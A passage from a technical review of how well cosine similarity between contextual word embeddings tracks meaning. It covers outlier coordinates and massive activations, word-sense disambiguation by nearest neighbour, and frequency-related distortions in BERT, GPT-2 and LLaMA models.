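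After seven principal components were removed, the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still scored poorly. Removing only one component helped RoBERTa's last layer, but removing any number of components did not significantly improve GPT-2's. Rank correlation improved the scores of every layer of every model, though often by less than standardisation did. Whitening, a method related to standardisation, also removes the correlations between coordinates.

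After standardisation, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, and sometimes better. Other researchers had taken the drop in raw scores to mean that late layers lose word meaning as they specialise in the training task. For averaged word vectors, at least, the late layers still contained the information, but the raw cosine didn't reflect it. Voita and colleagues found that next-word models lose information about the current token with depth. The two results are compatible, because averaging over hundreds of sentences can recover a signal that is faint in each one.

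Later work suggests that the benefit of standardisation depends on the model and the text. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compares the ranking of cosines before and after it. For LLaMA2, the two rankings correlated at 0.96 on natural English sentences but at only 0.65 on neutral ones, which give little context.

Parupudi removed ten principal components from the embeddings of 19 sentence-embedding models. In nine of the models, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. For these nine, the removal raised the average correlation with the reference labels from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten models, removing the components lowered the correlation by 0.014, evidently because they carried useful information. It therefore makes sense to check how much variance the largest coordinate holds before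 removing any components.

### Where the large coordinates come from

An early explanation concerns LayerNorm, the normalisation step in each layer of BERT. It shifts and scales a token's vector so that its coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that both the factor and the bias were unusually large at the same two coordinates in layer after layer of BERT. When they trained a smaller BERT themselves, such large values began to appear after about 50,000 steps.

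But the learned factors can't be the whole cause. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that extreme values persist in a GPT-2 model that has no separate scaling factor for each coordinate. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports them with every type of normalisation tested in transformers that, like GPT-2, normalise a layer's input.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, traced the large coordinates to the position signals in BERT and RoBERTa. BERT's signal for the first position already has an extreme value in the same coordinate as the later layers. They also trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position signals, and only the model with position signals developed the large coordinates. But the model without position signals could not use word order and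 predicted text very poorly, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 354 against 4.3. It may have lacked large coordinates because it learned so little.

Word frequency is another possible explanation. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the size of BERT's two outlier coordinates correlates with how often a token occurs in the training data. The correlation is strongest in the early layers for one coordinate and in the middle layers for the other. They found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model with only 30 to 40 distinct tokens, which fits their account. But they did find outliers in an image model, which has no word frequencies.

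More recent work points to the training algorithm. Most transformers are trained with Adam, which scales each parameter's update separately and so gives individual coordinates a special status. *From Attention to Activation* measured outliers by kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and grows with extreme values. Kurtosis was 140 after training with Adam and about 3 after training with plain gradient descent. However, the model trained with plain gradient descent also learned less well, a weakness similar to that of the RoBERTa experiment. *S2D* (2026) cites stronger evidence from an experiment in which researchers rotated the coordinate system Adam works in, and the outliers disappeared without hurting performance.

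These explanations can all be partly right. Adam may make it easy for single coordinates to grow, those coordinates may encode position and frequency, and the normalisation factors may carry them from layer to layer.

### Massive activations in larger models

Large language models also have extreme values that occur at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, called a value massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. LLaMA2-7B has at most four of them in a text. They lie in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They average about 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is 0.2. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

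Massive activations differ from coordinates that are large for most tokens. Sun and colleagues also found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held massive activations. A few extreme tokens barely affect an average over random pairs, which may explain why *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports a much lower average cosine for Llama-2 than for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

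Massive activations can still distort particular comparisons. Suppose they occur in two of LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 coordinates, and the other 4,094 have a typical size of 0.5. Two tokens with massive activations then have a cosine above 0.999, whatever the words are. If we average the embeddings of all the tokens in a 20-token sentence, including the first, the two coordinates still dominate, and two unrelated sentences have a cosine of about 0.95. Leaving out the first token and the affected punctuation avoids this.

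The problem also affects single words. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA 2 7B's vocabulary trigger massive activations when they come first. If single words were fed to this model without a start marker, nearly all of them would be almost identical by cosine similarity.

The same paper explains why the identity of the word matters so little. A first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text, which pushes its vector towards a direction that triggers the extreme values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that, across model families, these values arise in a single layer and are then passed on from layer to layer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the trigger further to one coordinate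 in the input of one feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

A few very large coordinates can also distort measures of anisotropy other than the average cosine. One such measure is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the strongest direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a large enough massive activation on the first token raises this share, even if the other tokens' vectors point in unrelated directions.

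### Do these coordinates do real work?

There is good evidence that many of these large coordinates are important to the model, so one might object to a similarity score that plays them down. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two outlier coordinates in all layers, its loss at filling in hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random coordinates left it at 2.31. Sun and colleagues found that zeroing four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B made the model useless.

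These results don't directly contradict the ablation test by Timkey and van Schijndel, who changed one late layer at a time. Kovaleva and colleagues likewise saw no disruption when they disabled the outliers only in BERT's last layer. But disabling last-layer outliers does disrupt some newer models. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) zeroed between 4 and 38 last-layer coordinates in eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen, but hardly changed in OPT and Gemma.

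However, a coordinate can matter to the model without carrying the meaning of a word. Sun and colleagues also replaced the massive activations with their average values, and LLaMA2-7B performed as well as before. If a constant can replace a value, that value carries no information the model needs about the particular word. In most of the models that Macocco and colleagues tested, the outlier coordinates raised the probability of common tokens such as "the", which has more to do with predicting the upcoming text than with the meaning of the current word. Standardisation also does not affect the model, since it changes only the copies of the vectors used to compute the cosine.

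The objection is stronger for models given further training on a specific task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, trained eight models on five yes-or-no tasks, then classified sentences using only the coordinate with the highest variance and a threshold. Average accuracy was 79.7% in GPT-2, close to the full model's 81.9%, but only 69.4% in BERT, compared with 83.6% for the full model. If "similar" means belonging to the same class, cosine similarity should reflect this coordinate in GPT-2, and standardising would reduce its weight to that of any other coordinate. The result doesn't show that the coordinate held the same information before the extra training.

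Some large coordinates seem to respond to subject matter even without such training. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) lists the tokens that produce the highest values in ten extreme coordinates. Several respond most strongly to the start marker, but one responds to "acids", "acid", "glycerol" and "lipids". Removing principal components could delete such a coordinate, while standardisation keeps it at an ordinary weight. Standardisation is therefore safer when nobody has checked what the large coordinates encode.

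## Do the different senses of a word separate by angle?

Self-similarity averages over all of a word's uses, so it can't show whether context moves the vector for "bank" towards one meaning or another. A more direct test is to compute the word's embedding in many sentences, label its sense in each, and compare the cosines between uses. If cosine tracks meaning, two uses with the same sense should score higher than two uses with different senses.

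Most studies test this indirectly, by using cosine to guess a word's sense in a new sentence (word sense disambiguation) and counting how often the guess is right.

### Guessing a sense from the nearest neighbour

The simplest method has four steps:

1. Run sentences with known senses through the model and store the vector for "bank" from each, along with its label.
2. Compute the vector for "bank" in a new sentence.
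3. Take its cosine with every stored vector for "bank".
4. Copy the label of the stored vector with the highest cosine.

One variant takes a vote among the k nearest vectors. Another averages the stored vectors of each sense into a centroid and picks the sense with the nearest centroid. Here are invented cosines for the new sentence "They tied the boat up at the bank".

| Stored sentence | Sense | Cosine with the new use |
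|---|---|---|
| We moored the canoe against the bank | riverside | 0.74 |
| Foxes had dug a den in the bank | riverside | 0.52 |
| The bank collapsed after the flood | riverside | 0.48 |
| She paid the cheque in at the bank | financial | 0.63 |
| He waited for her outside the bank | financial | 0.61 |
| The bank raised its rates | financial | 0.59 |

The single nearest neighbour correctly gives the riverside sense, but a vote among the nearest three gives the financial sense. The average cosine is also higher for the financial sense, at 0.61 against 0.58. The centroid method can still give the right answer. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, the riverside uses have a cosine of 0.4 with one another, and the financial uses have 0.7. The new vector then has a cosine of about 0.75 with the riverside centroid and 0.68 with the financial one, because averaging cancels much of what is particular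 to each riverside sentence.

A correct guess therefore doesn't require same-sense uses to be closer on average, since one good match among the stored sentences may be enough. High accuracy supports the claim that, among stored uses of the same word, the closest one tends to have the same sense. That is weaker than the claim that the word's senses occupy separate regions.

### Accuracy on real text

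In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues used the centroid method with the 12-layer BERT. Their labelled examples came from SemCor, a collection of texts annotated with WordNet senses. They reached an F1 score, which works much like the percentage of correct answers, of 71.1 on a standard set of test texts. ELMo had scored 70.1, and always choosing a word's most common sense scores 64.8. BERT's accuracy rose with every layer.

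People also struggle with WordNet's fine distinctions, which may partly explain why the gain over always choosing a word's most common sense is only six points. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2020) report in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* that human annotators agree with one another between 64% and 80% of the time on three of the five datasets in this benchmark.

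In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) compared the 24-layer BERT with two recurrent models, ELMo and Flair, by giving each word the sense of its single nearest neighbour. Two of their test sets, Senseval-2 and Senseval-3, come with training sentences for the same words.

| Method | Senseval-2 | Senseval-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common sense | 54.8 | 59.0 |
| Flair | 65.3 | 68.8 |
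| ELMo | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| BERT | 76.1 | 78.6 |

BERT's scores beat the best earlier systems on both test sets. On two others, where the labelled examples had to come from unrelated texts, the method fell about ten points short of the best trained systems. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples. When few stored sentences use the right sense, the nearest stored sentence may be close for some other reason. In one error, a marine takes cover behind a "grass bank" and throws a grenade, and the nearest stored sentence describes guns along a "river bank". Both sentences have a military setting, but WordNet lists the two uses of "bank" under different senses.

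Coarser distinctions are much easier. Loureiro and colleagues built a test of 20 nouns with two to five clearly different senses each, such as "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine. They took the sentences from Wikipedia, where a link on the word shows which sense the writer meant. Centroids from the 24-layer BERT reached an average F1 of 96.4, with every sense counted equally. Using only three labelled sentences per sense gave almost the same result.

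But much of this success may come from topic. Sentences about birds and sentences about building sites use different vocabulary, so in this test a vector that reflected only the topic would also separate the two senses of "crane". Loureiro and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that averaged static embeddings of the words in each sentence. It got 93.8% of cases right, compared with 94.0% for the 12-layer BERT. BERT did clearly better on rare senses, with an F1 of 94.5 against 84.9 when every sense counted equally, though the trained classifier was also biased towards common senses.

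### From guesses to cut-offs

If the senses separate cleanly, a fixed cosine cut-off should divide correct guesses of a word's sense from wrong ones. Loureiro and colleagues plotted the cosine between each test word and its nearest centroid. The cosines for wrong guesses ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9, while those for correct guesses were mainly above 0.75 for most words. More than 97% of guesses with a cosine above 0.75 were correct, but about 96% of all guesses were correct anyway, so the cut-off adds little.

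WiC, the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is harder because the same threshold must be used for every word. Wang and Zhang (2022) tried this with the 12-layer BERT in *Lost in Context?* and classified 66.9% of pairs correctly with the last layer and 63.5% with the first. People get about 80% right. A cosine that separates the two senses of *crane* can therefore be a poor guide to whether two uses of another word share a sense.

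### Related and unrelated meanings

Some ambiguous words are homonyms, with unrelated meanings, like the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball. Others are polysemous, with related meanings, like chicken the animal and chicken the meat. If cosine reflects degrees of similarity, unrelated meanings should be further apart than related ones.

Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, found that the different senses of a word do separate by angle in BERT. They asked 105 students to arrange the senses of 32 words on a screen, with related senses close together. They then averaged the BERT embeddings for each sense in SemCor and compared the cosines between these averages with the distances on the screen. The Spearman correlation was 0.565, against 0.06 for random arrangements. Unrelated senses were further apart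 than related ones both on the screen and in BERT, although Nair and colleagues themselves decided which pairs were related.

A better controlled experiment found almost no such difference. For *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen (2021) wrote four sentences for each of 112 words, usually changing only one other word so that topic, grammar and position stayed nearly constant. For "bat", the first sentence was "He saw a fruit bat", and the other three replaced "fruit" with "furry", "wooden" or "baseball". They had 77 students rate how related the two uses of the word were in each pair of sentences, from 0 to 4.

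The median rating was 4 for the same sense, 2 for different but related senses and 0 for unrelated ones. In a combined analysis of BERT and ELMo, same-sense pairs had cosines about 0.10 higher than different-sense pairs. But the difference in cosine between related and unrelated senses was small and not statistically significant.

Cosine also missed much of what people's ratings captured. Among pairs with equal cosines, people rated those that shared a sense about 1.9 points higher. Trott and Bergen conclude that cosine underestimates how similar two uses of the same sense are and overestimates how similar two unrelated meanings are.

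The two experiments probably differ because one compares averages and the other compares single uses. A centroid averages over many natural sentences, which cancels the peculiarities of each one. It also keeps any difference in topic, and unrelated meanings tend to occur in texts on different subjects. RAW-C compares single uses in nearly identical sentences, so the vectors can differ only by what one neighbouring word contributes. The relatedness of senses may therefore show up in BERT's centroids but not reliably in the cosine between two individual uses.

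People also seem to use information that BERT's cosine doesn't capture. *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022) provides ratings of how strongly each use of the RAW-C words involves perception and action. Uses with less similar ratings were less related, and adding the ratings improved predictions of relatedness even after accounting for BERT's cosine and whether the senses were the same.

The cosine does better than topic alone on natural sentences. Garí Soler, Apidianaki and Allauzen (2019), in *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes*, used a dataset in which annotators had rated pairs of uses of 56 words from 1 to 5 for similarity of meaning. A pair of sentences, one about a coach that people ride in and the other about a sports coach, scored 1.5. The cosine between BERT's vectors for the rated word correlated with the ratings at 0.52.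 Using the average over the whole sentence instead lowered the correlation to 0.29, so the word's own vector holds information about its use that is partly lost in the average.

The 0.52 is an average over words, and the values for individual words range from 0.81 for "fire" to −0.11 for "suffer". Ratings for "suffer" all lay between 3.6 and 4.9, which leaves little difference to rank. BERT also did better on words whose uses the annotators rated consistently.

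### The same sense in different words

Different words can also share a sense. In WordNet, "levels", "layers" and "strata" can all mean an abstract place with depth, as in "layers of meaning". Wang and Zhang measured the last-layer cosine similarity between uses of one word in the same sense, between different words in the same sense, and between random words.

| Model | Same word, same sense | Different word, same sense | Random words |
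|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| SenseBERT | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| XLNet | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In BERT, synonyms in context are nearly as close as repetitions of the same word, and both are well above the baseline. SenseBERT, whose training includes predicting broad WordNet categories, has the widest gap. The comparison has no column for the same word in different senses, so we can't tell how much of the 0.67 comes from sharing a sense and how much from sharing a word. Synonyms also share a part of speech and often a topic, which random words may not.

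GPT-2's gap of 0.02 does not prove that it represents senses poorly, because random words already have a cosine similarity of 0.97, which leaves only 0.03 of the scale. The earlier correction for anisotropy would divide each gap by the room above the baseline, giving 0.38 for BERT and 0.67 for GPT-2. But the table has only two decimals, so the GPT-2 figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.86, and a few rogue dimensions may dominate it in any case. Wang and Zhang also trained a small neural network to judge from two vectors whether the uses shared a sense. It was right 86% of the time with BERT and 60% with GPT-2. This is better evidence of a real difference between the models, although GPT-2 is at a disadvantage because it sees only the text before the word.

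The cosine between different words with the same sense rises from 0.3–0.7 at the bottom of the model to 0.6–0.9 at the top. Wang and Zhang take this to mean that deeper layers encode the shared sense. For uses of the same word, the cosine starts high, dips in the middle layers and mostly rises again. These cosines aren't adjusted for the similarity between random words, which Ethayarajh found also tends to rise in higher layers, so some of the increase may be unrelated to sense.

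### Word form, grammar and position

Uses of "bank" in any sense begin with the same token vector, which raises the cosine between them. To see how much of the similarity depends on the word itself, Wang and Zhang replaced the word with BERT's mask token, which the model learns to fill in from context. The average cosine between uses of the same word in the same sense fell only from 0.67 to 0.64, so context alone can produce most of the similarity. However, masked positions may resemble one another more than ordinary words do, and there is no separate baseline for them.

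A difference in part of speech can be mistaken for a difference in sense. The noun "balloon" and the verb "balloon" differ in grammar as well as meaning, so a vector that encoded only grammar would distinguish them. Nair et al. and Trott and Bergen avoided this problem by comparing nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs. Differences in grammar don't always prevent errors, though. In one case, the nearest neighbour of the verb "balloon" was a noun. When Wiedemann et al. allowed only stored uses with the same part of speech, accuracy on their coarse-grained test set rose from 81.1 to 85.2.

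Verbs are also harder than nouns. In tests by Loureiro and colleagues using WordNet's senses, the 24-layer BERT scored 75.1 on nouns and 63.2 on verbs. This is partly because WordNet divides verbs finely. It lists 41 senses of the verb "run", 12 of which involve motion. Merging senses that belong to the same subject area raised the scores to 83.7 for nouns and 76.6 for verbs.

The unusual similarity of first tokens also causes errors in WiC. When both target words in a pair came first in their sentences, the threshold method got 53.5% right, compared with 67.9% for the other pairs. Putting quotation marks around each sentence, so that the target was no longer the first token, raised accuracy on those pairs to 61.9%. Quotation marks hardly change what a word means, so the gain came from the change in position.

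Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024), in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, trained classifiers to recognise word senses from BERT's vectors. The classifiers worked well on short sentences where the target word always came second, as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", and poorly on longer sentences where its position varied. The longer sentences also came from different kinds of text and had very uneven numbers of examples per sense, so position may not be the cause. Vijayakumar and colleagues cite Haber and Poesio (2020), who found that a word's position and grammatical function could matter more than the shift in its sense.

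A word's vector in BERT can also vary with whether its sentence comes first or second in the input. BERT can take two sentences as one input, and it adds a different signal to the starting vectors of the tokens in each. Feeding in one sentence at a time removes this difference. *What do you mean, BERT?* (2019) fed BERT sentences in pairs and tested whether the uses of each word form coherent clusters. Nair and colleagues cite it as evidence that a word's vectors vary with position.

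Neighbouring text can also move a word's embedding towards the wrong sense. Coenen and colleagues took about 25,000 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses and joined each pair with "and". In the last layer, the share of words closer to the wrong sense's centroid rose from 2.4% to 8.2%. Adding a random sentence instead did not have this effect on the cosines. The 2.4% is probably too low for new text, since each centroid included the use being tested.

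### What plots and projections can hide

The best-known evidence for sense clusters comes from plots of word vectors. Coenen and colleagues plotted the vectors for "die" from 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and found three clear clusters, one for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, the points lay roughly in order of how many people had died. Wiedemann and colleagues plotted six senses of "bank" and found clear clusters for some of them in BERT, weaker separation in ELMo and almost none in Flair.

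Such plots reduce hundreds of coordinates to two. The methods used here, UMAP and t-SNE, are designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours, but the gaps between clusters don't correspond to angles in the original space. Principal component analysis keeps the directions of greatest variance and drops the rest, which still contribute to the raw cosine.

The senses of a word can form clear clusters even when the cosines between its uses are misleading. Suppose, for example, that every vector for "bank" has length 1 and is a sum of perpendicular parts. A part common to all uses makes up 80% of the squared length. A sense part makes up 5% and points in opposite directions for the two senses. A position part makes up 10% and points in opposite directions for early and late words. The remaining 5% is unrelated between uses. The cosine of two uses is then 0.80, plus 0.05 if their senses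 match or minus 0.05 if they differ, and plus 0.10 if their positions match or minus 0.10 if they differ.

| | Same position | Different position |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Different sense | 0.85 | 0.65 |

A plot of the sense part against the position part would show four distinct clusters, with each sense in its own half. The nearest-neighbour method would also make no mistakes, as long as some stored use matched the new one in both sense and position. Yet two uses with different senses in the same position have a cosine similarity of 0.85, higher than the 0.75 for two uses with the same sense in different positions.

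A learned projection can also hide the problem. Coenen and colleagues used sense labels to train a matrix that moves same-sense uses closer together and different-sense uses apart. In the example above, such a matrix could delete the position part and separate the senses perfectly. That would show that the vectors contain the sense, but not that their raw cosine reflects it.

The trained matrix raised accuracy in BERT's last layer only from 71.1 to 71.5, so raw cosine was already almost as good at picking the nearest centroid. The matrix helped much more in earlier layers, so raw cosine there did not capture a good deal of the sense information in the vectors.

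### When the clue comes later

Nearly all of these experiments used BERT or models of its generation. In most current large language models, as in GPT-2, a word's vector can't reflect clues to its sense that come later in the text.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested the Pythia models on RAW-C. It used only the nouns, or 504 of the 672 sentence pairs, because Pythia's vector for a word depends only on that word and the words before it. In RAW-C, the words that determine a noun's meaning come before it, as in "marinated lamb", while those that determine a verb's meaning come after it, as in "broke the promise". Pythia computes the same vector for "broke" in "He broke the promise" and "He broke the vase", so the cosine is 1. The short sentences that worked for BERT in the experiment by Vijayakumar and colleagues would not work for Pythia, because only "The" comes before the target word and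 every use of "newspaper" would have the same vector.

In a left-to-right model, the vector for "bank" in "The bank was muddy" can reflect only the word's general use, because no clue comes before it. The vectors for "was" and "muddy" can draw on "bank" and reflect the riverside sense, but comparing them means comparing different words. One solution is to give the model the sentence twice and use the vector for the second "bank", which comes after the whole first copy. The repetition may itself change the vector, so all the uses being compared should come from doubled sentences.

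## Why does cosine understate the similarity of common words?

In BERT, two uses of a common word tend to have a lower cosine similarity than two uses of a rare word, even when people judge the meanings to be equally close. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words* (Zhou et al., 2022) traces this to how often each word occurs in BERT's training data. If that explanation is right, a score of 0.8 between two uses of "avoid" indicates closer meanings than the same score between two uses of a verb that BERT rarely saw.

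### Two uses of the same word

Zhou and colleagues used Wikipedia and a large collection of books to estimate how often each word appeared in BERT's training data. For each of 5,423 sentence pairs from WiC, they averaged the target word's vectors over BERT's last four layers and computed the cosine. They analysed same-meaning and different-meaning pairs separately, so that a difference in the labels could not be mistaken for an effect of frequency.

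Each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the cosine between its embeddings in two sentences by 0.011 when the word had the same meaning in both and by 0.014 when the meanings differed. These decreases barely changed, to 0.010 and 0.013, after controlling for the word's number of senses in WordNet, whether it was a noun or a verb, and whether it had the same form in both sentences ("carry" and "carry" rather than "carry" and "carries").

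The fitted lines, before these controls, give the following average cosines:

| Occurrences in the training data | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Zhou and colleagues tuned a cosine threshold of 0.8 on the training items, which gave an accuracy of 0.66 on new ones. A single threshold causes errors because cosine also varies with word frequency, as the table shows. For words with 10,000 occurrences, the average cosine is above 0.8 whether or not the meanings match, and for words with a million, it is below 0.8 either way. Among the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, 54% are labeled "same meaning", but only 25% have a cosine above the threshold.

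The gap between the two columns, if anything, widens as words become more common, from 0.05 to 0.08. Among common words, then, pairs with the same meaning still score higher on average than pairs with different meanings, but both kinds score lower than they do among rarer words. This counts more against the claim that cosine measures all words on a common scale than against the claim that it ranks pairs by similarity of meaning.

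Frequency explains only about 13% of the variance in cosine within each group, so most of the variation has other sources. The fit statistics imply that pairs scatter around each fitted line with a standard deviation of about 0.08, which is as large as the widest gap in the table. Adjusting the threshold for each word's frequency would therefore still leave many errors.

### Different words

WiC only pairs a word with itself, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis on SCWS, using 214 same-word pairs and 1,406 different-word pairs. Each doubling of a pair's average frequency lowered the cosine by 0.020 for same-word pairs and 0.011 for different-word pairs. Controlling for the human rating reduced these drops to 0.018 and 0.008.

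An earlier preprint, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021), gives examples of the errors. It converts cosines to SCWS's ten-point scale and compares them with people's ratings. For "eliminate" and "out", the predicted rating was 0.76, while people gave 4.4. For "alcohol" and "chemistry", whose vectors vary much less between contexts, the predicted rating was 5.8 and people gave 3.6. So cosine can also overstate similarity, and "understate" here means relative to the other words in the set.

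Word frequency only slightly improves predictions of the ratings. Zhou and colleagues' model explained 44.3% of the variance in SCWS ratings using the cosine, the number of senses and whether the two words were the same. Adding frequency raised this to 44.6%. At a given cosine, doubling the frequency added about 0.08 points to the predicted rating, so a thousandfold difference would add about 0.8 points.

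The improvement is tiny partly because few SCWS pairs differ that much in average frequency. The standard errors imply that it typically varies by only about two doublings. The frequency effect therefore hardly matters for ranking an ordinary list of word pairs. It matters more when comparing very common words with rare ones, or when applying one cut-off to both.

### The bounding ball

To explain the effect, Zhou and colleagues measured how much space a word's vectors take up. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten sentences from Wikipedia, computed the word's vector in each, and found the smallest ball containing all ten vectors. The ball's radius rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency (correlation 0.62). Among the WiC words, frequency alone explained 48% of the variance in radius, the number of senses alone 45%, and the two together 58%.

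In their 2021 preprint, Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in country names. The balls for African countries had, on average, 85% of the radius of the balls for North American countries. North American and European countries also looked more distinct from one another in BERT's vectors than South American or African countries did.

The 2022 paper then argues, in two dimensions, that a larger ball makes cosine underestimate similarity. Let x be the centre of the ball for one word, r its radius, and w the vector of another word.

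1. Cosine ignores length, so we can scale every point in the ball to length 1. The scaled points fill an arc of the unit circle.
2. The ends of the arc lie on the two lines from the origin that just touch the ball. Each line makes an angle θ with the direction of x, where sin θ = r/‖x‖, so the arc spans 2θ.
3. Suppose that w lies along one of these lines, and that people call two uses similar when the angle between their vectors is at most φ.
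4. If the ball grows while w stays on the tangent line, the arc gets longer, but the part within φ of w does not. A smaller share of the word's uses then counts as similar to w.

For example, suppose the centre is 10 units from the origin and φ is 30°. Increasing the radius from 5 to 7.07 units widens the arc from 60° to 90°, which reduces the share of the arc that is close enough to w from a half to a third.

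The argument depends mostly on the assumption that w stays on the tangent line, and the paper gives no evidence for it. The preprint's version instead fixed the centre of the ball and let w lie anywhere. It showed only that a larger ball widens the range of possible cosines, which could raise a score as easily as lower it. The argument also assumes the points keep the same distribution within the ball as it grows.

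A larger radius does not necessarily mean larger angles. Making all of a word's vectors 1.5 times longer would make the radius 1.5 times larger but leave every cosine unchanged. This is a real concern because the average length of a word's vectors correlated with frequency at 0.68 in a subset of 10,000 words, more strongly than the radius did in the full sample.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not explain why a common word's embeddings are less similar to one another across contexts, since that depends on how the vectors are distributed inside the ball. The argument therefore explains none of the WiC results.

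### Spread in any number of dimensions

A simple identity covers both cases. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, describe a word's vectors by three numbers: their mean squared length Q, the squared length M of their mean vector, and their variance V around that mean. These always satisfy

Q = M + V

If a word's vectors all have about the same length, the average cosine between two randomly chosen uses is close to M/Q. In the sixth layer of BERT, "once" has M = 239.9 and V = 254.2, while "winked" has M = 404.5 and V = 81.1. The average cosine between two uses should therefore be about 0.49 for "once" and 0.83 for "winked".

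The same reasoning works for two different words a and b, with mean vectors μₐ and μ_b:

average cosine ≈ cos(μₐ, μ_b) × √(Mₐ/Qₐ) × √(M_b/Q_b)

Suppose the mean vectors of two words have a cosine of 0.9. The average cosine between a use of one word and a use of the other is 0.75 if both words vary as little as "winked", but 0.44 if both vary as much as "once". More variation between contexts lowers the score even when the mean vectors are equally close, in 768 dimensions as well as in two. We can't tell from the identity why common words vary more, or whether the variation reflects meaning.

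### Are common words used in more varied ways?

Perhaps common words really are used in more varied ways, and the lower cosine is correct. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *A New Formulation of Zipf’s Meaning-Frequency Law through Contextual Diversity*, start from this view. The linguist George Zipf observed in 1945 that frequent words have more meanings. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii replace the dictionary's count of meanings with the spread of a word's vectors over different directions. They scale each vector to length 1, compute the length l of the average, and define the spread as

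v = (1 − l²) / (l(d − l²))

where d is the number of coordinates. In the 12-layer BERT, v grew roughly as frequency to the power 0.06.

That exponent implies that a thousandfold rise in frequency lowers the average cosine between a word's uses from 0.80 to about 0.71. The controlled WiC slopes imply a fall of 0.10 to 0.13 over the same range. The two papers seem to have measured much the same thing, but one treats it as a distortion and the other as a sign of richer use.

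Two of Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii's results support the second reading. In the 12-layer BERT, a word's spread correlated at 0.47 with its number of WordNet senses, but in the smallest BERT they tested it hardly correlated at all, so the spread seems to reflect something that better models learn. They also shuffled the words of a corpus, which keeps every word's frequency but destroys its natural contexts. The spread then no longer rose steadily with frequency, and below about 10,000 occurrences it tended to fall. High frequency alone evidently doesn't cause the rise, although BERT may behave oddly on scrambled text.

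These trends describe averages over groups of 100 words. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (Ehara, 2026), which also treats spread as a measure of breadth of meaning, cites earlier work in which frequency predicted the number of dictionary senses well for such groups but very poorly for single words.

The WiC labels can't rule out this reading. "Avoid" is labeled as having the same meaning in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball", though staying away from people is not quite the same as dodging a ball. Common words may vary more in this way between uses that are labeled as having the same meaning. Controlling for the number of senses doesn't help much, because WordNet's list of senses leaves out the same fine differences.

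SCWS is a better test because people rated the particular uses on a graded scale. If common words received lower cosines because their uses differed more in meaning, controlling for the ratings should remove most of the frequency effect. It removed only about a tenth of the effect for pairs of uses of the same word and a quarter for pairs of different words. Noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain the rest. Individual SCWS raters often disagree, but by the standard formula, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of about 0.84.

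Varied use probably explains much of why the vectors of common words spread out, but people don't treat most of that variety as a difference in meaning. The lower cosine is therefore mostly an underestimate when compared with human ratings. The evidence is weakest for repeated uses of one word, where it comes from 214 pairs.

### Discounting vector length

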